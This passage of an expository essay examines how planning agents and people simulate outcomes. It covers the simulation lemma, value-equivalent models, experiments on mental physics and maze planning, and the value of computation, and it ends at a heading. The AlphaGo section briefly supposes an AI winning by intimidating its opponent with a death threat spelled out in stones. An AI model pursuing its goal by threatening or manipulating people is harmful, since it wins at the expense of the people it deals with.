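So far the agent's rules for predicting the next state have been correct, or nearly so. If the rules are slightly wrong, the errors accumulate. Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 99 per cent of the time, and that errors at different steps are independent. It gets a 100-step path entirely right only $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent, of the time. To get all 100 steps right 90 per cent of the time, it would need to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time at each step.

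But a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a bad choice. That depends on how much errors in the model change the scores. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits this change. If a model's probabilities and rewards are close enough to the true ones, the value it gives any policy over a given number of steps is close to that policy's true value. To guarantee this in their version, the errors must be four times smaller if the number of states or steps doubles, other things being equal.

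Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the modern form. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one. If $V$ is a policy's true value and $\hat V$ is the value that the model gives it, then

$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

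Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward for a step, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest total difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, summed over all next states. Half of $\epsilon_T$ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. The square in the last term means that errors in the transition function matter much more when the agent gives weight to distant rewards.

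This bound is often too pessimistic. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step for ever, and this eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the share that is still in the right place. After $t$ steps it is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, which is again 37 per cent after 100 steps with 1 per cent misplaced. Their improved bound is

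$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

If the model gets the rewards right, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Probability misplaced at each step | Older bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |

The improved bound can't be made smaller, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. Their case is like a permanent job that pays 1 a month. The model wrongly includes a 1 per cent chance each month of losing the job and never earning again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the job is worth 100, but its value in the model is about 50. An agent that used this model would give up the job for a single payment of 60.

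An agent that picks the plan its model rates highest loses at most twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best plan and overvalue the chosen one, each by up to the bound. In the first row of the table, the agent could lose at most about 1.7 out of 10. In the second row it could lose almost everything, so the guarantee is almost useless. These are worst cases, and an agent may lose nothing if its model still ranks the best plan first despite its errors.

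Kearns and Singh used their lemma to design a learner that may never need a complete model. Once the learner has tried every action in a state often enough, it counts that state as known. It treats all other states as a single unknown state. They prove that the learner always has at least one of two options. It can do nearly as well as the best possible agent while probably staying in known states, or it has a reasonable chance of soon reaching an unknown state and learning from it. For example, a newcomer who knows five streets in a city can live almost as well on those five as anyone could in the whole city, or has a good chance of soon finding a sixth.

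A newcomer to a city knows that there are streets still to explore. The simulation lemma likewise assumes that the model and the world have the same states and differ only in their probabilities and rewards. Its guarantee therefore does not cover a traveller whose model leaves out the possibility of rail strikes.

### What AlphaGo leaves out

The Go program AlphaGo simulates the game using a model of the stones, board and rules, but not of its opponent's psychology. It therefore never tries to win by frightening its opponent, although it could spell out a death threat in stones using only legal moves, and a nervous opponent might resign. A faster computer would let it examine more positions, but neither that nor a bigger board would add psychology to its model.

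AlphaGo trained on expert games and games against itself, which included almost nothing that could have taught it about fear. If its training had included accurate simulations of people who resigned when threatened, it might well have learned to threaten them. Training on a wide range of human writing includes many examples of threats. AlphaGo's limit therefore comes from its training, and more simulation inside the same model wouldn't remove it.

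A human Go player's model of a game covers more than AlphaGo's because it includes the opponent's nerves and tiredness, but it is much worse at predicting where a sequence of moves will lead. AlphaGo's model left out most of what was happening in the room, but this hardly mattered for winning at Go, and AlphaGo beat some of the best human players.

### Predicting only what affects the scores

AlphaGo's success suggests that completeness may be the wrong target. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an exact condition. An agent that plans with values scores a state $s$ by looking one step ahead:

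$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\,\big]$$

The Bellman update is the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $S'$, when a policy $\pi$ chooses the action $A$ and $v$ gives each state's value. A model is value equivalent to the world, for a set of policies and value functions, if it produces the same update as the world for every policy and value function in the set. It can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect those updates.

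For example, a traveller's model might predict that everyone who arrives by train gets wet on the walk from the station, although it actually stays dry nearly half the time. An ordinary traveller doesn't mind, but someone in a new suit would lose 8 points by getting wet:

| Result of taking the train | True probability | Model's probability | Value to an ordinary traveller | Value to a traveller in a new suit |
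|---|---|---|---|---|
| In time and dry | 0.45 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| In time and wet | 0.50 | 0.95 | 80 | 72 |
| Too late | 0.05 | 0.05 | −20 | −20 |

For the ordinary traveller, the train's true score is 75, and the model also gives 75 despite the false weather forecast. For the traveller in the suit, the true score is 71, but the model gives 67.4. If driving keeps the suit dry and still scores 70, the model wrongly ranks driving above the train.

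As the agent adds value functions, fewer false models remain accurate enough. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition function contains 180 numbers that can vary freely. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model has to be right for both actions and five independent value functions, at most 100 degrees of freedom remain. With 10 independent value functions, none remain, so only the true transition function is accurate enough.

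Value equivalence therefore makes the earlier argument about new goals precise. An agent with many goals needs a model much closer to the real environment than an agent with one goal does, although planning for even one goal can involve several value functions.

A limited agent can benefit from ignoring details that don't affect its score. A model trained in the usual way, to make the observed transitions as likely as possible, may use its capacity on such details. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), which builds on the earlier paper, makes the same criticism. Grimm and colleagues compared the two approaches on small tasks, such as finding a way through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained models both ways on experience collected at random, then used each model to plan and tried the plans in the real task. The value-equivalent models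 generally did better, especially when the models had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle also helps explain the success of larger systems such as MuZero.

### Knowing in advance what matters

To use value equivalence, an agent has to know which policies and value functions it will need. Grimm and colleagues raise this problem and offer two partial answers. In some problems, planning produces only a limited family of value functions, so the model only has to be right for those. The agent usually can't identify this family beforehand, but it may discover it while learning, by adjusting its model to fit the values that come up.

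The other answer starts from the agent's own limits. If an agent groups wet and icy roads together and so gives them the same value, a model that distinguishes them is no more useful to it than one that is right about the group as a whole. This answer tells designers what to train the model on, but it only guarantees that the model suits the agent. An agent that doesn't distinguish wet roads from icy ones may still drive too fast on ice and crash.

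An agent can't tell whether something affects its scores without some idea of what that thing does. The traveller in the new suit, for example, has to suspect that rain matters before deciding to model it properly. Savage faced this problem with small worlds, and value equivalence doesn't remove it.

An agent can learn part of this from its mistakes. If the train keeps scoring worse than the model predicted, the agent knows that something is missing and can look for it. This works well for delays, which are common and do little harm each time. It works badly for rare events such as rail strikes and for fatal mistakes, so the agent also needs at least rough knowledge of many things that have never affected its scores.

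## What experiments show about how people evaluate actions

Someone adding a plate to a stack can usually tell, before letting go, whether the stack will hold. Psychologists have used judgments like this to test Craik's suggestion that people run small models of the world in their heads. They have also used mazes and board games to study how far ahead people look and what they ignore. These results help assess the main objection's premise that people evaluate only a few outcomes of a few options.

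### Judging whether a tower will fall

The best-known evidence for mental simulation comes from *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013). Thirteen people saw 60 towers, each a random stack of ten blocks, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each tower would fall. Each person judged every tower six times and, after each answer, saw what the tower did in an accurate computer simulation.

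The researchers compared these ratings with a model they call an intuitive physics engine, which resembles the software that moves objects in video games. It works as follows:

1. The model moves each block slightly at random, because a person can't see exactly where the blocks are. It matched people best when the typical shift was 20 per cent of a block's shorter side.
2. It may push the blocks very gently, with about the force of a light tap, to allow for a breeze or a bump.
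3. It applies gravity, friction and collisions over many short steps to find out where the blocks end up.
4. It repeats this with different shifts and pushes, then averages the share of blocks that fell.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simulation with no random shifts or pushes had a correlation of 0.64. People were right only 66 per cent of the time about whether a tower would fall.

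People rated one delicately balanced tower among the least stable of all, although it stayed up. The noisy model makes the same mistake, because almost any small shift brings that tower down. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared successes that people do something like what the model does, because any good method of judging towers would share people's successes.

The same model also predicted people's judgments in other tasks. When ten people predicted which way each tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89 per cent of the towers, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. When some blocks were ten times heavier than others, the correlation between people's judgments and the model's was 0.80, but it dropped to 0.63 for a version that left out weight. Another ten people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or yellow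 blocks would fall off. The correlation there was 0.89, or 0.68 if the model left out obstacles fixed to the table. A model that used only features such as the height of the tower, with no physics, matched people's judgments less closely in every experiment.

Battaglia and colleagues also estimated how many simulations a person runs to judge a tower. The more simulations someone averages, the less their answers should vary when they see the same tower again. People's answers varied about as much as they would with three to seven simulations. This may be enough for most purposes. If a tower falls in 80 per cent of possible simulations, the majority of five simulations will be right 94 per cent of the time.

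This supports the premise that people evaluate few outcomes, and also explains how people's average ratings could match the model so well. Each tower received 78 ratings, so if each rating came from only five simulations, the average would reflect about 390.

*A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* accepts that people's predictions match noisy simulations on many tasks, but points out that people might get comparable results from rules that covered physical behaviour in general. One rule might be that an object with nothing under its centre tips over. But to predict a collapse, someone would have to apply such rules to one block, then to whatever it hit, and so on, which would be hard to distinguish from a rough simulation.

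### Judgments that don't fit a simulation

Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019), in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, looked for mistakes that a simulator shouldn't make. A physics engine that wrongly predicts where a block will land still keeps track of the block.

In one experiment, 100 people saw an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers, and had to pick the one that showed how the tower would end up. The other three pictures were impossible because, for example, they had an extra block or a block of a different shape. The original tower stayed on the screen. On average, people got 6.33 of the 14 questions right, compared with 3.5 for guessing. They did best when three blocks were missing, but were still right only 69 per cent of the time. When one block had changed shape, they were right 19 per cent of the time, worse than guessing.

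This is weaker evidence against simulation than it seems. A person has to compare the imagined pile with four pictures, and could get that wrong even after a good simulation. Colour also doesn't affect how blocks fall, so a simulation might reasonably leave it out. But shape does, and Ludwin-Peery and colleagues find it hard to see how someone could simulate a tower well enough to judge its stability but not well enough to notice a missing block.

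The second experiment tested whether people could predict the order of events. Sixty people watched the first two seconds of 12 clips in which, for instance, a red ball and a blue ball rolled down separate ramps, and predicted which would reach the ground first. They were right on an average of 4.77 clips, fewer than the 6 expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen scenes where the slower ball seemed to be winning, so the result doesn't show that people are usually this bad. But someone who mentally simulated both balls moving at the same time should not have been wrong so consistently.

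In the third experiment, another 60 people saw a cannonball flying towards a falling pink sphere. They estimated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. At another point, they estimated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because the first happens whenever the second does. Yet people rated the second 7.29 percentage points higher on average. If people based each estimate on a separate batch of five simulations, they could make this mistake by luck in a single case, but luck should not make the second event's average rating higher.

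In *Efficient Partial Simulation*, Elizabeth Bonawitz, Tomer Ullman and their co-authors suggest an explanation in which people still simulate, but only the parts of a scene that they think are relevant. Someone asked only about the sphere may leave out the cannonball, then add it when a question mentions it. Suppose the sphere lands on the grass in 30 per cent of simulations without the cannonball, and gets hit and lands there in 50 per cent of simulations with it. The person then answers 30 per cent when asked whether the sphere will land on the grass, and 50 per cent when asked whether the cannonball will hit it and it will land there.

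This explanation also fits how people said, after the experiment, they had answered. Those who said they had imagined the scene made larger errors of this kind than others did. If the error came from not simulating, we would expect their errors to be smaller. This isn't strong evidence, because people may not know how they reach such judgments.

In the other two experiments, far more people said they had used rules than said they had imagined the scene, though many may do both. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) reviews evidence that simulation alone doesn't fully explain people's judgments in demanding or unfamiliar conditions, and combines simulation with shortcuts. A shortcut can also be the sensible choice. For example, people don't need to imagine grains of sand colliding to predict whether the sand will stay inside a closed can when someone shakes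 it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is still no strong consensus between accounts based on simulation and those based on features and shortcuts.

### How many moving objects people can imagine

If people simulate only part of a scene, that part may be very small. Balaban and Ullman (2025) concluded from a series of experiments in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* that people can probably simulate only one moving object at a time.

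Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) reports that people could easily imagine the path of one ball after it disappeared from view, but couldn't do this for two balls at once. They seemed to imagine one ball's movement and then the other's. Balaban and Ullman got the same result when the balls disappeared naturally behind something and when the physics was extremely simple. They also ruled out a lack of motivation as the cause.

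The limit seems to come from having to imagine the objects moving. People can watch several moving objects at once, and they can imagine more than one object if the objects stay still. In an essay in Undark, a researcher describes experiments in which people imagined several images at once, and their performance fell to chance at about three or four items.

It is hard to see how someone who can imagine only one moving ball could simulate a collapsing tower of ten blocks. They might treat the top half of the tower as a single object that tips over, or follow one block until it hits another and then follow that one. Either method could produce a good guess about whether the tower will fall while losing track of individual blocks, which would reconcile the high correlations with the poor performance on missing blocks. Imagining one object at a time might also explain why people get the order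 of two events wrong, since nothing synchronizes the two imagined movements. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments with falling balls did not test them on towers.

The limit may matter less for a traveller deciding how to get to the airport, because "the train is late" can stand for thousands of moving objects. It is stronger evidence against the idea that people choose by simulating the world in detail.

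### How far ahead people look

A person may also simulate accurately but stop too soon. To study this, psychologists often use a version of four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is easy to learn, but there are about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ positions in which it is not yet over, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*.

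Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported in 2023 that players of such a game plan further ahead as they gain expertise. Since planning is invisible, researchers have to infer its depth by fitting a model to people's moves. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes one for expert players, which works roughly like this:

1. It starts from the present position, considers every legal move, and scores the position that each would produce.
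2. It picks a promising position, usually one with a high score, and considers every legal move from there.
3. It uses the new scores to revise the scores of the earlier moves that led there.
4. After 636 rounds of this, it stops and chooses a move.

The figure of 636 is an average estimated from people who had played for hours, and it corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. No position has more than 36 legal moves, so the model scores fewer than 23,000 positions before it chooses a move, which is less than one in 500 billion of the positions in the game. The paper's title describes people's simulation of games they have never played as "fast and flat", meaning that it doesn't look far ahead.

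*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* reports that a model of planning has described people's moves in four-in-a-row well, both in the laboratory and online. The model's moves resemble people's when it is set to consider 636 positions, but nobody has observed players considering that many. A player who recognizes a strong pattern can make the same move as someone who has searched for it, so any estimate of how deeply players search depends on how well the model captures what experts see without searching.

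How far ahead people plan also depends on the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* tested people on eight groups of gem-collecting problems. The easiest group required looking one step ahead and the hardest required eight. The researchers compared people's first plans with those of eight computer planners, each of which looked a different fixed number of steps ahead. In every group, the planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the problems required matched people's plans on the most problems.

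So people seem to vary how far ahead they plan, rather than always looking as far as they can, which would waste effort on easy problems. It isn't obvious how they know when to stop, since they can't be sure how many steps a solution takes until they have found it. They might satisfice, looking one step ahead, checking whether that is enough, and going further only if it isn't.

### Stopping at a large loss

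Another way to save effort is to drop unpromising branches early. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) found in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* that people do this even when it costs them money. Forty-six volunteers learned to move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. They won or lost a known amount with each move. They had to plan two to eight moves ahead to finish with as much as possible, so the longest problems had 256 possible sequences.

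Some moves led to a large loss, but a gain of 140 could come right after it. The loss was 140 for one group of volunteers, 100 for another and 70 for the last. In the group that could lose 140, an equally good sequence of moves always avoided the loss, so volunteers could ignore what came after it without lowering their best possible total. In the other groups, the best sequence often included the loss.

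Suppose someone considers losing 70 and then gaining 140, but has a probability $g$ of stopping the simulation at the loss and counting everything after it as zero. On average, they will value the sequence at

$$-70 + (1-g)\times 140$$

With $g = 0$, the sequence is correctly valued at 70, but with $g = 0.5$ it seems to be worth nothing. A safe sequence worth 20 looks better when $g$ is above about 0.36.

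Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the volunteers' choices. A model in which volunteers looked ahead to the end of every sequence predicted 77 per cent of choices. The best model predicted 91 per cent, and allowed for volunteers to stop looking ahead early in general, to stop specifically after a large loss, and to be attracted to boxes that had been rewarding before. Forty of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves, and this tendency was no weaker in the groups where it led to worse results.

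Stopping partway through a sequence explained the volunteers' choices better than a dislike of losses did, although they also treated a loss as about 1.4 times as important as a gain of the same size. Someone who hates losses may still consider the whole sequence and reject it, but the volunteers often seem not to have considered the gain at all.

The habit of stopping was also stronger in people who reported more symptoms of low mood, although all the volunteers were healthy. Two people with the same knowledge and goals could therefore choose differently because one stops thinking sooner when something bad comes up.

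This weakens the defense that an artificial agent can evaluate only a few outcomes because people do the same. The volunteers did simplify a large problem, as that defense says people do, but some of them earned less as a result. An agent that imitated them would save computation but make the same mistake.

### What people leave out of the model

In the experiments on loss, people skipped some of the sequences. People can also simplify the model itself, which makes every sequence easier to think about. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact account of which details a person with limited attention should keep.

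Their participants moved a dot through a maze that contained seven obstacles. Someone planning a route could take any of the obstacles into account and ignore the rest. For each set of obstacles $c$, the researchers worked out the best plan $\pi_c$ for a maze that contained only those obstacles, then checked how well this plan would do in the real maze. The value of the simplified maze is

$$VOR(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

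$U(\pi_c)$ is the plan's result in the real maze, where each move subtracts 1, and $C(c)$ is the number of obstacles the person has to think about. For example, if a person needs 14 moves when ignoring an obstacle and 11 when considering it, the values are −14 and −11 − 1 = −12, so the obstacle is worth considering. Also considering a second obstacle, in a far corner where it doesn't affect the route, would lower the value to −13, so it is better to leave that one out.

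In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes. After each maze they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle, and they generally gave higher ratings to the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should consider.

To test whether people just notice whatever is near their path, the researchers designed mazes with obstacles far from the best route but important for choosing it, as a closed bridge can be for a driver who then takes another road. In one version, 78 people could see the obstacles only before they started to move, and afterwards had to say which of two places had contained an obstacle. The theory predicted which obstacles they would remember.

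Two control experiments checked whether planning was responsible. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, but did a different task. In the other, 80 people moved through the mazes by following a trail of crumbs along a planner's route, so they made the same moves without having to plan them. Even after accounting for what these people remembered, the theory still helped to predict the planners' answers. In another version, the obstacles were hidden and people had to point at them with the mouse to see them. People were more likely to look at the obstacles that mattered, and looked at them for longer.

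This is good evidence that people tailor their models to the task. It fits the idea of value equivalence, that a model only has to be right about what affects the scores, but the experiments don't show how people do this. To find the best simplification, the researchers' program tried all 128 sets of obstacles and solved the maze for each, which is much more work than solving the full maze once. Ho and colleagues say they don't mean this procedure as a description of how people think.

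Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people reduce the computation a simulation needs by adding objects only as they become relevant. A person starts simulating with very few objects in mind, uses the simulation to guide where they look next, and adds anything they see there that could matter. Someone planning a walk across a crowded room might imagine going straight to the door, look along that line, notice a chair and plan a way round it, without ever thinking about the bookcase behind them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, their model added only a small share of the objects but still made useful predictions.

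The method is probably worse at finding a closed bridge far from the route someone first imagines. It also needs something to look at, so a traveller can't discover a rail strike by looking along the imagined route to the station unless they already suspect that they should check the news.

### How options come to mind

The people in these mazes knew they could move in four directions. Outside the laboratory, people often have to think of the options first. In 2021, Adam Morris and colleagues concluded that the options that come to mind tend to be those that have worked well in the past, even when they don't suit the present situation. People then think more carefully about these few options.

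For example, someone who has to cook dinner when the oven is broken may first think of their favourite roast, remember that they can't make it, and then compare the soup and the salad that also came to mind. The method usually works because what was good before is often good again. But a traveller who has had many successful meetings in person might consider the car and the train and never think of a video call.

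If this is right, people evaluate actions in two ways within a single decision. They use stored values from past experience to produce a few options, then use a model to compare them. An artificial agent that did only the second step would lack much of what makes human deliberation manageable.

### Planning and habit

Psychologists attribute choices based on stored values to a model-free system and choices based on planning to a model-based one. *Models of morality* points out that the model-free system can favor an action that has usually turned out well, such as pushing a door, even when the result will be bad this time.

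The two systems often lead people to the same choice. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published an experiment, now known as the two-step task, that became the standard way to tell the systems apart. In a simplified version, a passenger might choose between two buses. The red bus usually goes to the harbour and the blue bus usually goes to the market, but each sometimes goes to the other place. The passenger sometimes finds money on arrival, and the chance of finding it at each place changes slowly.

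Suppose the red bus unexpectedly goes to the market and the passenger finds money there. Someone who relies on stored values takes the red bus again because it just led to a good result. Someone who plans takes the blue bus, because the market is now the better place and the blue bus is more likely to go there.

| Last trip on the red bus | Stored values favour | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual destination, money | red | red |
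| Usual destination, no money | blue | blue |
| Unusual destination, money | red | blue |
| Unusual destination, no money | blue | red |

Only the trips to an unusual destination distinguish planning from habit. Daw and colleagues found signs of both in people's choices, and many researchers took this to mean that people mix the two.

There are two main doubts about this reading. First, Thomas Akam and colleagues argued in 2015 that an agent could show the same pattern of choices as a planner without planning. It could learn to follow a rule such as "after finding money at the market, take the blue bus", without imagining a journey. Second, someone who misunderstands the task may plan with the wrong model, and their choices can then look like habit. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received better instructions relied mainly on planning. So the balance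 between planning and habit that the task seems to measure may partly depend on how well the experimenter explained the task.

The experiment with six boxes is separate evidence that people combine planning with habit. From one of the boxes, a volunteer could lose 20 by moving to a box that gave access to a large reward, or gain 20 by moving elsewhere. With two or more moves left, the loss was worth taking, and volunteers took it 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the reward, so they should always have taken the gain. But about 40 per cent of the time, they still moved to the box that had often led to the reward. A model based only on habit nevertheless explained their choices far worse than one that looked ahead. The volunteers were clearly planning, but past experience also influenced them when it no longer applied.

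Frederick Callaway and colleagues asked in 2022 whether people plan as well as possible, given that thinking takes effort. They tracked people's planning through their mouse movements and compared it with a model that makes the best use of limited thinking. Like the model, people changed their strategy to suit the problem, and the model described them better than any single simple rule. But people departed from the model in systematic ways.

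### From laboratory tasks to life decisions

The premise that people evaluate only a few outcomes holds up well if "few" means few relative to all possible outcomes. It is less clear that they always evaluate as few as two or three. People run only three to seven simulations of a falling tower, but an expert at four-in-a-row may do the equivalent of scoring thousands of positions.

Counting the outcomes people imagine also leaves out the past experience they have stored as values. A commuter who compares two routes by how good each feels may imagine no outcomes, but each feeling may summarise hundreds of past journeys. That experience lets the commuter choose with very little evaluation. An artificial agent that considered equally few outcomes without comparable experience would probably choose much worse.

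The experiments may also misrepresent how people think outside the laboratory. *Tangled Physics* reports that people made striking errors when they had to draw the path of a weight cut loose from a swinging pendulum. They did much better when they saw the pendulum move and had to catch the weight in a cup. Researchers have found similar improvements after making other tasks more natural, which suggests that artificial tasks can make people seem less capable than they are.

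People don't always make accurate predictions about familiar objects. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* points out that people overestimate how much an object's weight affects the speed of its fall, even when they can handle the real objects before predicting. They also misunderstand reflections when looking at real mirrors.

There is a bigger difference between these tasks and a decision such as whether to change careers. In the maze, the obstacles were on the screen, the goal was marked and everyone knew shorter routes were better. The volunteers with the six boxes knew what each move would win or lose. Someone considering a new career has to think of the alternatives, guess at consequences years away, and decide how much to care about money, friends and free time. They may make the decision only once, so they have little chance to learn from the result.

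The evidence about people's limits therefore seems more likely to carry over to real-life decisions than the evidence about how well people cope with those limits. If someone can't imagine two balls moving in an almost empty scene, they probably can't imagine every way a new job could affect their family. But someone who ignores the right obstacles in a maze may still ignore the wrong facts when buying a house, because some of the house's problems are hidden, unlike the obstacles in the maze.

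## How much simulation is worth its cost

Someone who judges whether a tower will fall from a few simulations will sometimes be wrong where a hundred simulations would have been right. Whether that is a fault depends on how much time and computing power the extra simulations would have taken. Bounded rationality, the study of good choice by agents with limited time, knowledge and computing power, treats thinking itself as a use of limited resources. Deciding how complete a simulation should be then means deciding when the agent should stop simulating.

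### What one more simulation is worth

In the airport example, driving scores 70 and the train scores 75. Suppose the traveller could spend a few minutes working through what they know about the traffic, and that this would show driving to be worth either 85 or 55, with equal chance. They would drive if it were 85 and take the train if it were 55, for an average score of 80. That is 5 points more than taking the train without further thought, so working through the traffic is worthwhile only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 5 points.

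Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this idea its standard form in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). The value of computation is the expected improvement in a choice from one more step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. For a single simulation $c$, after which the agent acts, it is

$$VOC(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a EU(a\mid \text{result of }c)\big]-\max_a EU(a)-\text{cost}(c)$$

For the traveller, this is 80 − 75, or 5, minus the cost. Eric Horvitz and colleagues had already defined an "expected value of computation" in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* and applied it to high-stakes medical decisions.

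A simulation is worth something only if it might change what the agent does. If the train scored 90, the traveller would take it whatever the traffic was like, so simulating the traffic would be worth nothing. If the train scored 70, the same as driving, the same few minutes of simulation would add 7.5, even though the traveller would learn the same amount about the traffic in both cases.

The value of simulation also grows with the stakes. If every score in the example were ten times larger, the simulation would add 50 instead of 5, and the traveller could justify thinking for longer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions AI systems that adjust their effort in this way by first choosing how precisely to calculate.

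The example so far assumes that the simulation is always right. If it correctly told a good day from a bad one only 80 per cent of the time, a forecast of a good day would raise the expected score of driving to 79, and the simulation would add 2 instead of 5. If it were right two thirds of the time or less, it would add nothing, because even a forecast of a good day would not make driving look better than the train. An agent with a poor model should therefore often simulate less than an agent with a good one.

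An agent also has to choose which option to simulate, and this depends on what else it could do. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives an example, shown here with its numbers multiplied by 100. Option A is equally likely to be worth 150 or −150, and option B is equally likely to be worth 175 or 25. The agent can find out exactly what A or B is worth, but each check subtracts 20 from its payoff. It also has a safe option whose value it knows.

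If the safe option is worth 0, the agent should look into A first, because learning that B is worth only 25 would not by itself change its choice of B. If the safe option is worth 100, the agent should look into B first, because a bad result would make it switch. The agent therefore can't decide which option to look into first by rating each one separately.

Many game-playing programs choose which moves to simulate with a rule developed for choosing among slot machines, where every try costs money. Hay and colleagues point out that this rule makes a program simulate bad-looking moves too rarely, even though simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The rule also doesn't specify when to stop simulating. The rules they derived from the value of computation did better at Go.

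### When to stop

Usually an agent can run many small simulations, and each one affects whether the next is worth running. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes choosing what to compute as a decision problem inside the agent. The states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and each computation has a cost. The value of a computation includes what the agent might gain from further thinking. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

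Suppose that catching the flight is worth 100, and that a bus gets there in time half the time. A car gets there in time either one third or two thirds of the time, and before thinking about it the traveller considers both equally likely. The traveller can imagine one drive at a time, and the imagined drives succeed as often as real ones would. Each costs half a point. The probabilities come from an example in Hay and colleagues, and the costs are added here:

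| When the traveller stops | Imagined drives, on average | Score before costs | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before imagining any drive | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| After one | 1 | 52.8 | 52.3 |
| When successes and failures differ by two | 3.6 | 55 | 53.2 |
| When they differ by three | 7 | 56.5 | 53.0 |

Knowing for certain how reliable the car is would raise the score to 58.3. But the best rule for this traveller is to stop simulating when the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. The traveller will then pick the worse option one time in five, and being right more often would not be worth the extra simulation.

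A simpler rule is to stop as soon as one more simulation would not be worth running on its own. Here that rule stops too early, after the first imagined drive. If that drive succeeds, the car looks better than the bus, and a failure on the second would only bring them level. But two or three failures in a row would change the traveller's mind, so it is worth going on. Hay and colleagues prove that the rule never continues for longer than it should, and say that it often stops far too early.

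They also prove a limit on how much the best rule thinks. If $c$ is the cost of each simulation and $N$ is the number of simulations, then

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\le \frac{\text{value of knowing everything}}{c}$$

In the first airport example, knowing everything about the traffic is worth 5, so an agent that loses 0.5 with each small step should take at most 10 steps on average. In the example with the bus, knowing everything is worth 8.3, which raises the limit to about 17 steps, though an agent following the best rule averages only 3.6.

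The limit applies to the average, and a particular decision can exceed it. About once in 1,500 decisions, the traveller will have imagined 18 drives, nine of them successful, and given up 9 points seeking an answer that was never worth more than 8.3. The traveller should still continue, because the 9 points are gone either way and the next few drives are worth as much as the first few were.

The agents in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* that over-analysed their options seem to have lacked a good way to judge when another simulation would help, and a better simulator would not fix that.

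### Choosing after one imagined future

Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that an agent may often do best by imagining very few outcomes, sometimes only one. Suppose that one of two options turns out better 70 per cent of the time, both in reality and in the futures an agent imagines. If the agent imagines one future and picks the option that does better in it, it will choose the usual winner 70 per cent of the time and be right $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$, or 58 per cent, of the time. Imagining three futures and going with the majority would raise this to about 61 per cent, and imagining unlimited futures would raise it only to 70 per cent.

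Now suppose that the agent faces one such choice after another, that imagining a future takes one second, and that carrying out a choice takes ten:

| Futures imagined per choice | Chance of being right | Right choices in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 58% | 53 |
| 3 | 61% | 47 |
| 5 | 63% | 42 |

Imagining only one future is best here because the agent can use the time it saves to make more choices. If carrying out a choice took a minute, imagining three futures would be better than imagining one. The argument doesn't apply to someone who has months to make a one-time decision.

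This helps to explain how people could do well with only a few simulations, but it doesn't mean they could do well with a poor model. The single imagined future is useful because it comes from a model with the right probabilities. If an agent's model had those probabilities reversed, more simulation would make its choices worse. The agent would be right 42 per cent of the time with one imagined future, 39 per cent with three and 30 per cent with unlimited futures.

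### The best program for a machine

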